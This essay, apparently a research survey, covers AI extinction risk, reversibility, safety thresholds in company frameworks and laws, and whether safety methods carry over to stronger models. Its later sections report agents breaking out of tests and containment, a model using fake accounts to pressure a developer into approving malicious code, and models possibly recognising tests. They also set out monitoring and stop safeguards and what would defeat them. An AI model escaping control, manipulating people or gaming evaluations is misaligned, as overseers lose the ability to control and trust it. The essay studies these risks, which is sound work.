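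In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that scales up a technology, which is either good or bad, and can never scale it down again. The firm learns both by scaling up, which may entrench something dangerous, and by letting time pass, which postpones the gains. Its interests differ from the public's, perhaps because other people bear much of the harm or because the firm gets an unusually large share of the gains. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an "adaptive speed limit", a ceiling on the technology's scale at each date that the regulator can raise as evidence arrives.

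Flexibility also has drawbacks. Sunstein notes that people sometimes do better by binding themselves in advance, as Ulysses did before he heard the Sirens, and a regulator that expects pressure from industry might want to do the same. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, of the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon later, so it needs no binding promise. This assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same, so a regulator that came to serve the industry could still drop the policy.

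In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, a company can start, wait, or run a pilot, which costs relatively little and shows how the technology works in its own organisation. The paper also repeats a warning that a series of decisions counts as a real option only if the possible loss is bounded and a meaningful choice remains for later. A chatbot trial in one office meets these conditions, but a test of a system able to defeat humanity may not, because, as the first-attempt argument holds, the test itself could be the catastrophe.

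When to pause is a separate question from whether to pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pauses of equal length at different stages of AI development. Existing systems could cause a catastrophe during a pause, while researchers are still learning. A pause therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe if and only if the future danger it removes exceeds the danger during the pause.

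In one scenario, the probability of catastrophe without a pause is 75%. If safety research is equally productive at every stage and its results stay useful, a pause at the "Automated Coder" stage cuts this to 15%, and no later pause does better. If stronger models make research more productive and early results go out of date, the same pause cuts it only to 30%, while a later one cuts it to 27%. Whether people pause matters far more here than which of the two dates they choose.

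"Waiting" can mean opposite things. In climate policy it means continuing to emit carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries, so waiting has irreversible effects. In AI it usually means not building a system. In a climate model in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting is better if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if they learn slowly and a tipping point may be near. Option value is a reason to prefer whichever choice people can reverse, which may or may not be inaction.

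The economist Thomas Schelling argued that future generations will be richer, and so better able to pay to solve their own problems. This is a reason to do less about climate change now. The same reasoning favors leaving superintelligence to later generations, who might be better equipped to build it safely.

### What delay costs

Delay can also do permanent harm. "We are often dealing, then, with irreversibilities, not irreversibility," Sunstein writes. A country that burns less coal to slow climate change may rely more on nuclear power, which also risks irreversible damage. Keeping things as they are can even be the less reversible choice. *Reversibility as a sustainability criterion for project selection* examines a plan for about 500 kilometres of power lines to seven communities in northern Manitoba that had relied on diesel generators. It found that building the lines was more reversible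 than keeping the generators.

If the project in the worked example were a vaccine, people might die while others waited to find out whether it was safe. If those deaths count as a loss of 50, waiting yields 31 instead of 81, which is less than the 40 from starting a project that nobody can stop.

Bostrom makes this kind of argument about superintelligence, since about 62 million people die each year and it might save many of them. He compares developing it to risky surgery. A patient who waits may get a better surgeon, but could also die first. In his basic timing model, which counts only people now alive, the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Very fast and very slow progress in safety both favour an earlier launch.

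A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose launching superintelligence today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and safety research reduces that risk by a fixed fraction each year. Suppose also that 2.5% of the people now alive die each year, which matches Bostrom's assumption that they have 40 years left on average. The table shows how many whole years of waiting would give a person the best chance of living to see a safe launch.

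| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay | Chance of living to see a safe launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9 years | 64% |
| 50% | 4 years | 88% |
| 99% | 1 year | 97% |

In the top row, waiting a year lowers the risk only from 50% to 49.5%, which doesn't make up for the people who die in the meantime. In the bottom row, the first year removes almost all the risk, so there is little reason to wait a second.

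These results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom's model also uses a constant rate, but 170,000 deaths a day are only about 0.76% of the world's population each year, because most people still have decades to live. At that rate, the best delay in the 10% row is 19 years instead of 9. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so the best delay is probably between 9 and 19 years.

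If people care less about benefits the further off they are, longer delays become best in Bostrom's basic model, because the extra centuries of life count for less. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, so that researchers could study the actual system. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

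Someone who counts future generations weighs delay very differently. If humanity could last a billion years, a one-year delay loses about a billionth of its future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about one in a billion. Bostrom had planned to analyse timing from this standpoint too, but he left this for future work that he says he might never do. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds it "abhorrent" to argue for faster AI development in present circumstances, although at 58 he has more to gain from rapid medical progress than most younger people.

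Some risk of extinction is also worth taking in other models. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept more. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Charles Jones in which AI speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In that model, how long people should run the AI depends strongly on how quickly extra income loses its value to them, and they should accept much more risk if the AI also lowers mortality.

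Sunstein warns that preserving a society's flexibility may also harm the people least able to bear it. If a pause makes everyone else safer but delays a cancer treatment, nobody can compensate the patients who die waiting for it.

### Whether extinction is a special case

We can add extinction to the worked example by replacing the bad project's losses with a single loss, L, that comes as soon as the project starts and leaves nobody to stop it. Starting now yields 90 − 0.1L. If people learn whether the project is good while they wait, waiting yields 81, so it is better than starting now when L is more than 90.

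If people learn nothing by waiting, then waiting yields 81 − 0.1L, which is less than starting now yields, however large L is. The choice is then between starting now and never starting, and never starting is better if L is more than 900. Similarly, in Bostrom's model, it is best never to launch superintelligence if the risk is extremely high and safety research achieves almost nothing.

In this calculation, extinction is only a large loss, and any other loss of the same size that came at once would give the same answers. Making L infinite would set extinction apart, but the model could then no longer rank the choices. People who wait could also die out, for example in a pandemic, so every choice would have an infinite expected loss.

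*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats recovery separately from prevention. For example, if the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and people would recover from nine out of ten, the chance of an unrecoverable one is 1%. Better prevention and better preparation for recovery would both lower that chance, though the paper notes that the two may depend on the same institutions. It also counts collapse and disempowerment as existential outcomes only if people can no longer restore what they have lost.

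Extinction is what mathematicians call an absorbing state, one that cannot be left. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each century lasts 100 centuries on average, and one with a 0.1% chance lasts 1,000, but the chance of humanity returning after extinction is zero. The difference between 0.1% and zero matters a great deal if humanity could otherwise last a billion years, but little if something else would destroy it within a few centuries.

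Classifications of harm don't settle the question either. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) treats reversibility and duration as features that change how severe a harm is, and doesn't put irreversible harms in a separate class. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes one precautionary principle for irreversible harms and another for catastrophic ones, partly because people underestimate how much catastrophic losses matter. The loss of a rare frog species falls under the first principle, and a terrible but recoverable pandemic falls under the second. Human extinction falls under both, but so does a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

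Extinction does make one abrupt difference, because nobody is left to learn from the failure. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a bad technology causes losses period after period, but the firm and the regulator are always there to respond to new evidence. Even when people survive, though, knowledge has option value only if they can act on it. People living under an AI-enforced regime might understand exactly how it took power and still be unable to use that knowledge.

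## How laws, company rules and expert surveys measure severity and irreversibility

Legislators and AI companies have had to decide which dangers need special rules without agreement among philosophers. Their rules specify how severe an outcome must be to qualify and, in some cases, whether it matters that the outcome is irreversible. Extinction would qualify, but so would far smaller disasters. California's threshold, for example, is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

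### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the policy by which the company decides when a model is too dangerous to release, or even to go on developing, without stronger safeguards. In this version, dated April 2025, OpenAI reserves its closest tracking for capabilities that create a risk meeting five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
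- Measurable: tests can show how close a model is to having the capability.
- Severe: the outcome could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: people could not bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or could not avoid it because no feasible remedy exists.

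The last criterion covers harms that are immediate and harms that nobody could remedy. If a cyberattack shuts down a country's hospitals, people feel the harm at once, so the attack qualifies even if engineers restore every computer within a week. A harm that builds up over twenty years qualifies only if nobody could remedy it. Irreversibility is therefore enough to meet this criterion but not necessary. People can't respond to either kind of harm in the usual way, because they lack either the time or the means.

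OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. It included self-improvement partly because a rapid acceleration in AI research could be "potentially irremediable". Each kind has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases dangers that already exist, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat with "no ready precedent", and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

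The stricter duties depend on novelty rather than the number of deaths. OpenAI accepts that it may need safeguards against "harms that have never been realized", which partly supports the claim that extinction needs its own methods. But its example of a Critical biological threat is a new pathogen that kills millions, which would leave billions of people alive to respond.

OpenAI's list can also leave out risks that are severe and irreversible. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a lower "research" category, partly because nobody can fully study their development without classified information. It put a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown in the same category, because its account of how that would cause severe harm was not yet mature. That ability is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear most. OpenAI can't set a useful threshold for something it doesn't know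 how to measure, but as a result some of the worst outcomes get less formal attention than better-understood ones.

Persuasion, which OpenAI had tracked since 2023, was the omission that drew the most notice. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described the company as no longer seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its criteria, but didn't say which ones. It also said many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would deal with them through other policies, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations.

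Persuasion probably fails several of the criteria. Propaganda usually works slowly, other people can answer it, and researchers would struggle to trace thousands of deaths to one model's arguments. But these are also reasons to start measuring persuasion early, because a company that waits for unmistakable harm will have no baseline to compare it with.

OpenAI based its criteria partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which also required outcomes to be instantaneous or irremediable. Google DeepMind, which has similar technology and is also concerned with severe harm, made the opposite decision from OpenAI on persuasion. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, to cover models that could cause severe harm by substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

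### The rewriting of 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. By August 2026, it had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might already have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. During testing, another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presents both developments as signs of growing risk.

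OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to the computing power required.

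On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold under the April 2025 framework, which the company was still using. Both developments concerned cyberattacks, which can meet the fifth criterion simply by being fast. They gave OpenAI good reason to improve its monitoring and containment, but no obvious reason to change its position on slower harms.

### Deaths and dollars in American law

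California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". As enacted, the law defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

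The model must also contribute in one of three ways. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Without meaningful human oversight, it could carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law, which has a lower threshold for deaths and injuries.

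These definitions don't include irreversibility. A factory explosion that kills 60 people and a takeover that kills everyone both count as catastrophes if an AI model contributed in one of the listed ways. The law therefore gives developers no special reason to prioritize preventing a takeover, though they are free to do so.

Legislators can agree on a low threshold without agreeing about whether extinction is likely or what future generations are worth. It also gives officials something to enforce, whereas a penalty that applied only after extinction would deter nobody, for the same reason that liability fails. But the threshold still excludes some useful warnings. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that it led OpenAI to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had once opposed.

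### Systemic risk in the EU

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security covers "systemic" risks but sets no minimum number of deaths or financial losses in dollars.

To count as systemic, a risk must come specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products and services built on those models. The code also lists features that make a risk more likely to be systemic. The risk may grow with a model's capabilities or number of users, materialise faster than people can respond, or set off further harms. A few people may be able to cause disproportionate damage, and the harm may be difficult or impossible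 to reverse.

So irreversibility counts towards a risk being systemic but isn't required. This treatment is close to Sunstein's idea of an amplifier. The treatment also allows for degrees of irreversibility, since it includes both harms that nobody could repair and harms that would take extraordinary effort to repair.

The AI Act counts an event as a "serious incident" if it causes even one death, but a disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. If hackers cut off a region's electricity for a week and engineers then restored it completely, the disruption might not qualify, although the event would if anyone died as a result.

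Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The manipulation requirement put persuasion back on OpenAI's list of risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's obligations in California and Europe, includes all four. It sets out three tiers of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, because OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory". The company thinks that monitoring how people use a model will catch influence operations better than testing the model before release. That is plausible, because the success of a propaganda campaign depends on who runs it and how many people it reaches.

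This newer document did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI therefore has one list of dangers that it chose and another that the law helped to shape, and only the second includes manipulation.

### A survey of 272 experts

Surveys can cover harms that companies and legislators leave out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI, ranging from discrimination to weapons. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025, before the Hugging Face breach.

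For each risk within their expertise, participants estimated the likelihood of different levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), over the next five years. "Substantial" harm meant, for example, 1 to 99 casualties, and "severe" harm meant up to a million deaths. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or comparable damage to society, such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

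Participants considered two scenarios. In one, governments and organisations took no additional measures against AI risks. In the other, they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity in the first scenario.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
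| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The average severities are almost identical, so their order means little. The small gap between centralisation of power and weapons is more informative. The chance of catastrophe from environmental harm, and from inequality and unemployment, also stayed above 10% even with pragmatic measures. These are mostly slow harms of the kind OpenAI's criteria tend to exclude.

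All participants chose the three risks that most concerned them. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by 26.8% of participants, followed by centralisation of power at 23.5%, so the experts were far from agreeing on a single priority.

### How much the scale can measure

These percentages include catastrophes that fall far short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues compare them with estimates from forecasting tournaments that used a much higher threshold for catastrophe, about 800 million deaths. The tournament estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The survey's figures also can't simply be combined, because one event, such as a war fought with AI, could account for several of the catastrophes. Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new measures. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe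 would be 85% likely, but the study did not estimate the combined chance.

The money threshold may explain part of the gap between the survey and the tournaments. Dividing each rule's threshold in dollars by its threshold in people is one way to see this. The table uses 2,000 for OpenAI's "thousands" of people and $200 billion for its "hundreds of billions" of dollars.

| Threshold | People | Money | Money per person | Extinction as a multiple of the threshold |
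| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million | 164 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million | 82 million |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | 2,000 killed or gravely injured | $200 billion | $100 million | 4.1 million |
| Top of the Delphi scale | 1 million killed | $100 billion | $100,000 | 8,200 |

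Nobody meant these thresholds to put a price on a life, but the comparison shows how differently they weigh money against deaths. US transport regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that rate, $100 billion equals about 7,700 deaths, far fewer than a million. It is also less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. An expert who expected AI to cause an expensive recession could therefore give the same answer as one who expected a million people to die.

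Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, noting that experts may have concentrated on whichever type of harm was easiest to quantify, and that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They gave that comparison only as an example and did not establish it through a survey. To place lock-in on such a scale, people would need to specify how long the regime would last and how badly it would treat its subjects. A brutal regime that fell after ten years and a milder one that lasted ten thousand would both be hard to place.

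Putting deaths and lock-in on one scale makes people compare them, and it supports the critics' point that an outcome can be catastrophic without killing anyone. But the scale stops at 5, so extinction gets the same score as a terrible pandemic that ends after two years. Like Bostrom's grid, the scale has no separate measure of irreversibility. The survey therefore can't show whether experts think extinction is different in kind, or even how much worse they think it is than a million deaths.

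### Harms that fall outside the rules

California's SB 53 would not treat a faulty hiring program as a catastrophic risk, even if it wrongly cost 200,000 applicants $10,000 each over five years. The total loss of $2 billion would be twice the law's threshold for property damage, but lost wages are not damaged property, and the losses would come from thousands of separate decisions. The program also would not have helped make a weapon, committed one of the crimes the law lists or escaped anyone's control.

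The same problem applies to slow harms, even if they eventually become much larger. If the accumulating disruptions that Kasirzadeh describes caused society to collapse, a definition based on a single incident might cover only the last disruption.

Violations of a person's rights can fall below the thresholds even when they seriously harm that person. Police wrongly jailed Angela Lipps, but nobody died, and the $10 million she is seeking is 1% of California's $1 billion threshold. Discrimination would also usually fail OpenAI's "net new" criterion, because landlords and employers discriminated long before they had AI.

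Companies and regulators have reasons for leaving such harms out. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get "attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that other policies address many smaller harms. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for particular uses of AI, including hiring and many kinds of police work, and bans some uses. California has civil-rights regulations on automated hiring decisions. Employers can also correct a discriminatory hiring process themselves, but only the developer can change a model before its release.

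This division of labour is reasonable only if the other rules work. New York City's law on hiring algorithms, for example, has had little effect. The experts in the Delphi study also assigned developers of general-purpose AI high or primary responsibility for nearly all 24 risks, including many that company frameworks leave to others. They judged that users and the public, who have the least power to prevent these harms, are the most vulnerable to them.

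Listing a risk in a company's framework does not guarantee protection from it either. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) compares the framework with a public catalogue of AI risks and examines which actions it requires and which it merely allows. For example, OpenAI's leaders can reject its safety advisers' recommendations.

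Permanent regimes are the hardest case to classify. A government that used AI to rule forever would easily meet the "irremediable" half of OpenAI's fifth criterion. But if it kept its subjects healthy and the economy growing, it might never cause the deaths, injuries or economic damage that OpenAI requires for "severe" harm. Experts in the Delphi study could still have given that regime the highest score on their scale.

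## Whether lessons and methods carry over from bounded harms to extinction

Companies that write special rules for catastrophic risks still borrow methods from industries that deal with smaller risks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI proposed that developers write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be "safety cases", comprehensive arguments from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI expects rigorous safety cases to be harder to write for AI, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

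Whether lessons and methods from smaller failures also help prevent extinction is largely an empirical question. If they do, the claim that extinction risk needs its own methods is at least exaggerated. Nobody can test this on extinction itself, but researchers can check whether a method that worked on one generation of models still works on the next.

People have also learned about preventing nuclear war without having to fight one. In November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command displayed a large Soviet missile attack because exercise data had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed nothing, and the command later moved such tests to a separate site. The computer was not trying to deceive the officers, however, and the case for special methods is strongest for AI systems that would hide their failures.

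### Who works with whom

If extinction needed entirely different methods, the people who study it would have little reason to work with those who study discrimination or surveillance. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often they do. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 terms typical of AI safety and 102 typical of AI ethics. They then used a language model to discard papers that belonged to neither field. Of the 6,442 that remained, 44.6% matched only safety terms, 45.9% only ethics terms, and 9.5% both.

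Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. Of the collaborations, 83.1% stayed within one community. Five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

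These figures probably overstate how much researchers avoid each other. Authors get their labels from their papers, and a joint paper counts towards each coauthor's label, so two people who have only ever published together always get the same label, however they came to work together. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it breaks the connection between a label and the papers behind it. Of the 4,564 authors, 51% also had a mixed record.

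Roytburg and Miller call the links between the communities fragile because they depend on a few people. The top 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the communities, and that share falls to zero when the 100 best-connected authors are removed. But 1% of 4,564 authors is only about 46 people, so removing 100 would almost certainly remove most of them. The share also falls to zero in the randomised networks, and with shuffled labels it starts at 52.9%, not far below the real figure.

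Fewer than one paper in ten combines the two vocabularies, so a gap remains, but we can learn little from it about the problems themselves. Heart surgeons and cancer specialists seldom write papers together because their patients need different treatment. Two rival economics departments may seldom do so because their members dislike each other, and a co-authorship network could look the same in both cases. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual", because the two fields share many themes, but their network doesn't measure whether a method from one field works in the other.

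Researchers would have to apply methods from one area to the other to find out whether they carry over. Roytburg and Miller suggest using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to audit systems for the biases that ethics researchers look for. They also propose a shared benchmark that would test whether a model can resist attempts to get round its safeguards while treating different groups fairly.

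### What published safety research is about

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary safety engineering. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, followed up the references of 11 influential papers, and classified the resulting 383 papers by the kind of risk each addressed.

The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as a slight blur that makes a program misclassify an image. The next groups, in descending order of size, covered lack of monitoring, badly specified systems, lack of control, unsafe exploration by learning agents, deliberate attacks, and conditions that change over time. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", included the few papers that directly discussed extinction or superintelligence. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see close parallels with older fields.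 Testing an agent in a simulated world resembles training a pilot in a flight simulator, and the practice of proving that a program stays within set limits comes from hardware and software verification.

They worry that people who equate AI safety with preventing extinction will drive away engineers who could help, and will make sceptics about extinction resist sensible precautions. They still want researchers to study existential risk.

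Their search method affected what they found. One of their three safety terms was "robust", which machine-learning researchers routinely use when writing about noise. They also acknowledge leaving out online forums and most preprints and company reports, where much of the work on extinction appears. Still, Silva and Oduro's later count of conference papers also found little safety research about catastrophe.

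Most peer-reviewed research labelled AI safety is about ordinary failures and uses fairly ordinary methods. This is a good reason not to treat the whole field as a campaign about extinction, but it isn't evidence that the same methods would prevent extinction. A flight simulator works because engineers understand aerodynamics well and a wing responds to the air in the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test.

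### Problems that both communities share

People often divide research on AI's effects into "near-term" and "long-term". According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, near-term issues are fairly well understood and have concrete examples, while long-term issues arise from much more advanced systems, perhaps far in the future. But the long-term label also covers lasting effects on race relations and the distribution of power, which existing systems can also cause.

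In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue that this division hides what researchers really disagree about. They replace it with four dimensions: how capable the AI is, when its effects occur, how certain or well understood they are, and how extreme they are. The table applies these to some of the cases in earlier sections.

| Harm | AI capability | Timing | Understanding | Extremity |
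| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongful arrest after a face match | Existing | Now | Good | One person at a time |
| Runaway feedback in policing | Existing | Over years | Fairly good | Residents of a city |
| AI agents breaking into a company's computers | Existing | Now | Partial | A few organisations so far |
| Permanent regime enforced by AI | Much greater | Perhaps for millions of years | Speculative | Nearly everyone |
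| Human extinction caused by AI | Much greater | Perhaps within a decade | Speculative | Everyone |

The break-in resembles wrongful arrest in its timing and in involving existing capability, yet people who fear extinction find it especially alarming. The table also helps show why methods might not carry over. A tool may stop working because the system is more capable, not because the possible harm is extreme. A very capable system whose only goal was to steal money would be just as hard to inspect as one whose goal was to kill everyone.

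Opacity is the clearest shared problem. Researchers need to know which features of an application affect a hiring program's answer to tell whether it is inferring applicants' race, and what a model's internal calculations represent to tell whether it is concealing a plan. They can use some of the same techniques for both, and can check them on the hiring program first, because they can change an applicant's details and see whether the predicted effect occurs.

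Lessons about human oversight also carry over. Police in Fargo gave a face match too much weight, and a manager who approves hundreds of an AI agent's actions every day may likewise trust the agent too much. In both cases, an organisation has to give somebody the time, information and authority to reject what the machine proposes. These are old problems of accountability, and AI companies can learn a good deal from work on wrongful arrests about how human review fails.

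Face-recognition software does not try to hide its mistakes from a detective, but an AI agent with goals of its own might. Work on this problem can also draw methods from auditors and counter-intelligence officers, who have long experience with people who hide things, though mostly with opponents about as clever as themselves.

### Whether success survives a stronger model

Developers already rely on lessons from weaker models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four lines of evidence that its models don't have undiscovered misalignment (badly wrong goals) that is severe and pervasive, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the new ones. Anthropic judges that each line alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely".

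Several lines of evidence, like several safeguards, help most if they would fail for different reasons. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them would weaken at least two lines of evidence, the test results and Anthropic's experience with earlier models, because that experience also comes partly from tests. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow. It also assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

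Tests can become nearly worthless if models recognise them. Suppose researchers think a model has a 10% chance of having dangerous hidden goals, and suppose safe models always pass their test. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance to about 1%. If most of the dangerous models recognise the test, so that it catches only 10% of them, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%.

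Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

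Anthropic's opponents and defenders can both quote this review, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts both halves of it in one heading. For the claim that methods carry over, the reason for the low estimate matters more than the estimate itself. The reason was mainly the model's limited ability, which protects people only until developers build a more capable model. If it had been mainly safeguards and training, developers might have carried those over to the next model. The review was fairly lightweight, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

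Evidence about whether training carries over is disputed. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness that they were being tested. If training explains the improvement, developers learned from a failure and applied the lesson to later models, but if awareness explains it, they may have learned very little.

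In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. She thinks it is hard to set a confident upper limit on the risk even for the next few months, because AI that improves itself might suddenly become far more capable. Her reasoning is close to the first-attempt argument, but her remedy is ordinary science. She wants outside investigators to propose hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

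### Learning from the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR's investigators concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test would score them. The harm was bounded, and both companies could investigate the break-in and strengthen their defences.

ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some training. OpenAI also promised better security for its research environments and closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning. On 20 September, another research model got out of a restricted training environment and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October.

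In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a fuller set of safeguards. Each would hinder a dangerous system, but each also relies on an assumption that might not be true of a much stronger one.

| Safeguard | What it does | What it needs from a stronger system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier training without live internet access | Keeps a misbehaving model away from other people's computers | No way out that engineers have overlooked |
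| Close monitoring of models that staff use | Lets people notice trouble early | Reasoning and actions that reveal its aims |
| A central system that stops a job's output within 35 seconds of an order | Limits the damage | No copies on computers outside OpenAI's control |
| Reviews before staff use and before public release | Gives people time to refuse | Similar behaviour before and after the review |

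Flying became safe through the same kind of cycle. When the kill switch failed in September, OpenAI had a reason to build a stop system that worked, and it did so within two months. But the September failure came about a month after the first round of changes, and OpenAI could make a second round only because that failure, like the earlier one, was bounded.

People can therefore learn by this method only while failures stay bounded, but what they learn can also help to prevent extinction, to the extent that the conditions in the last column hold. A householder who fits a better lock after a burglary, for example, is also safer from murderers. These events thus support the resilience view, though Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly answer that none of the safeguards has yet faced a system able to defeat humanity.

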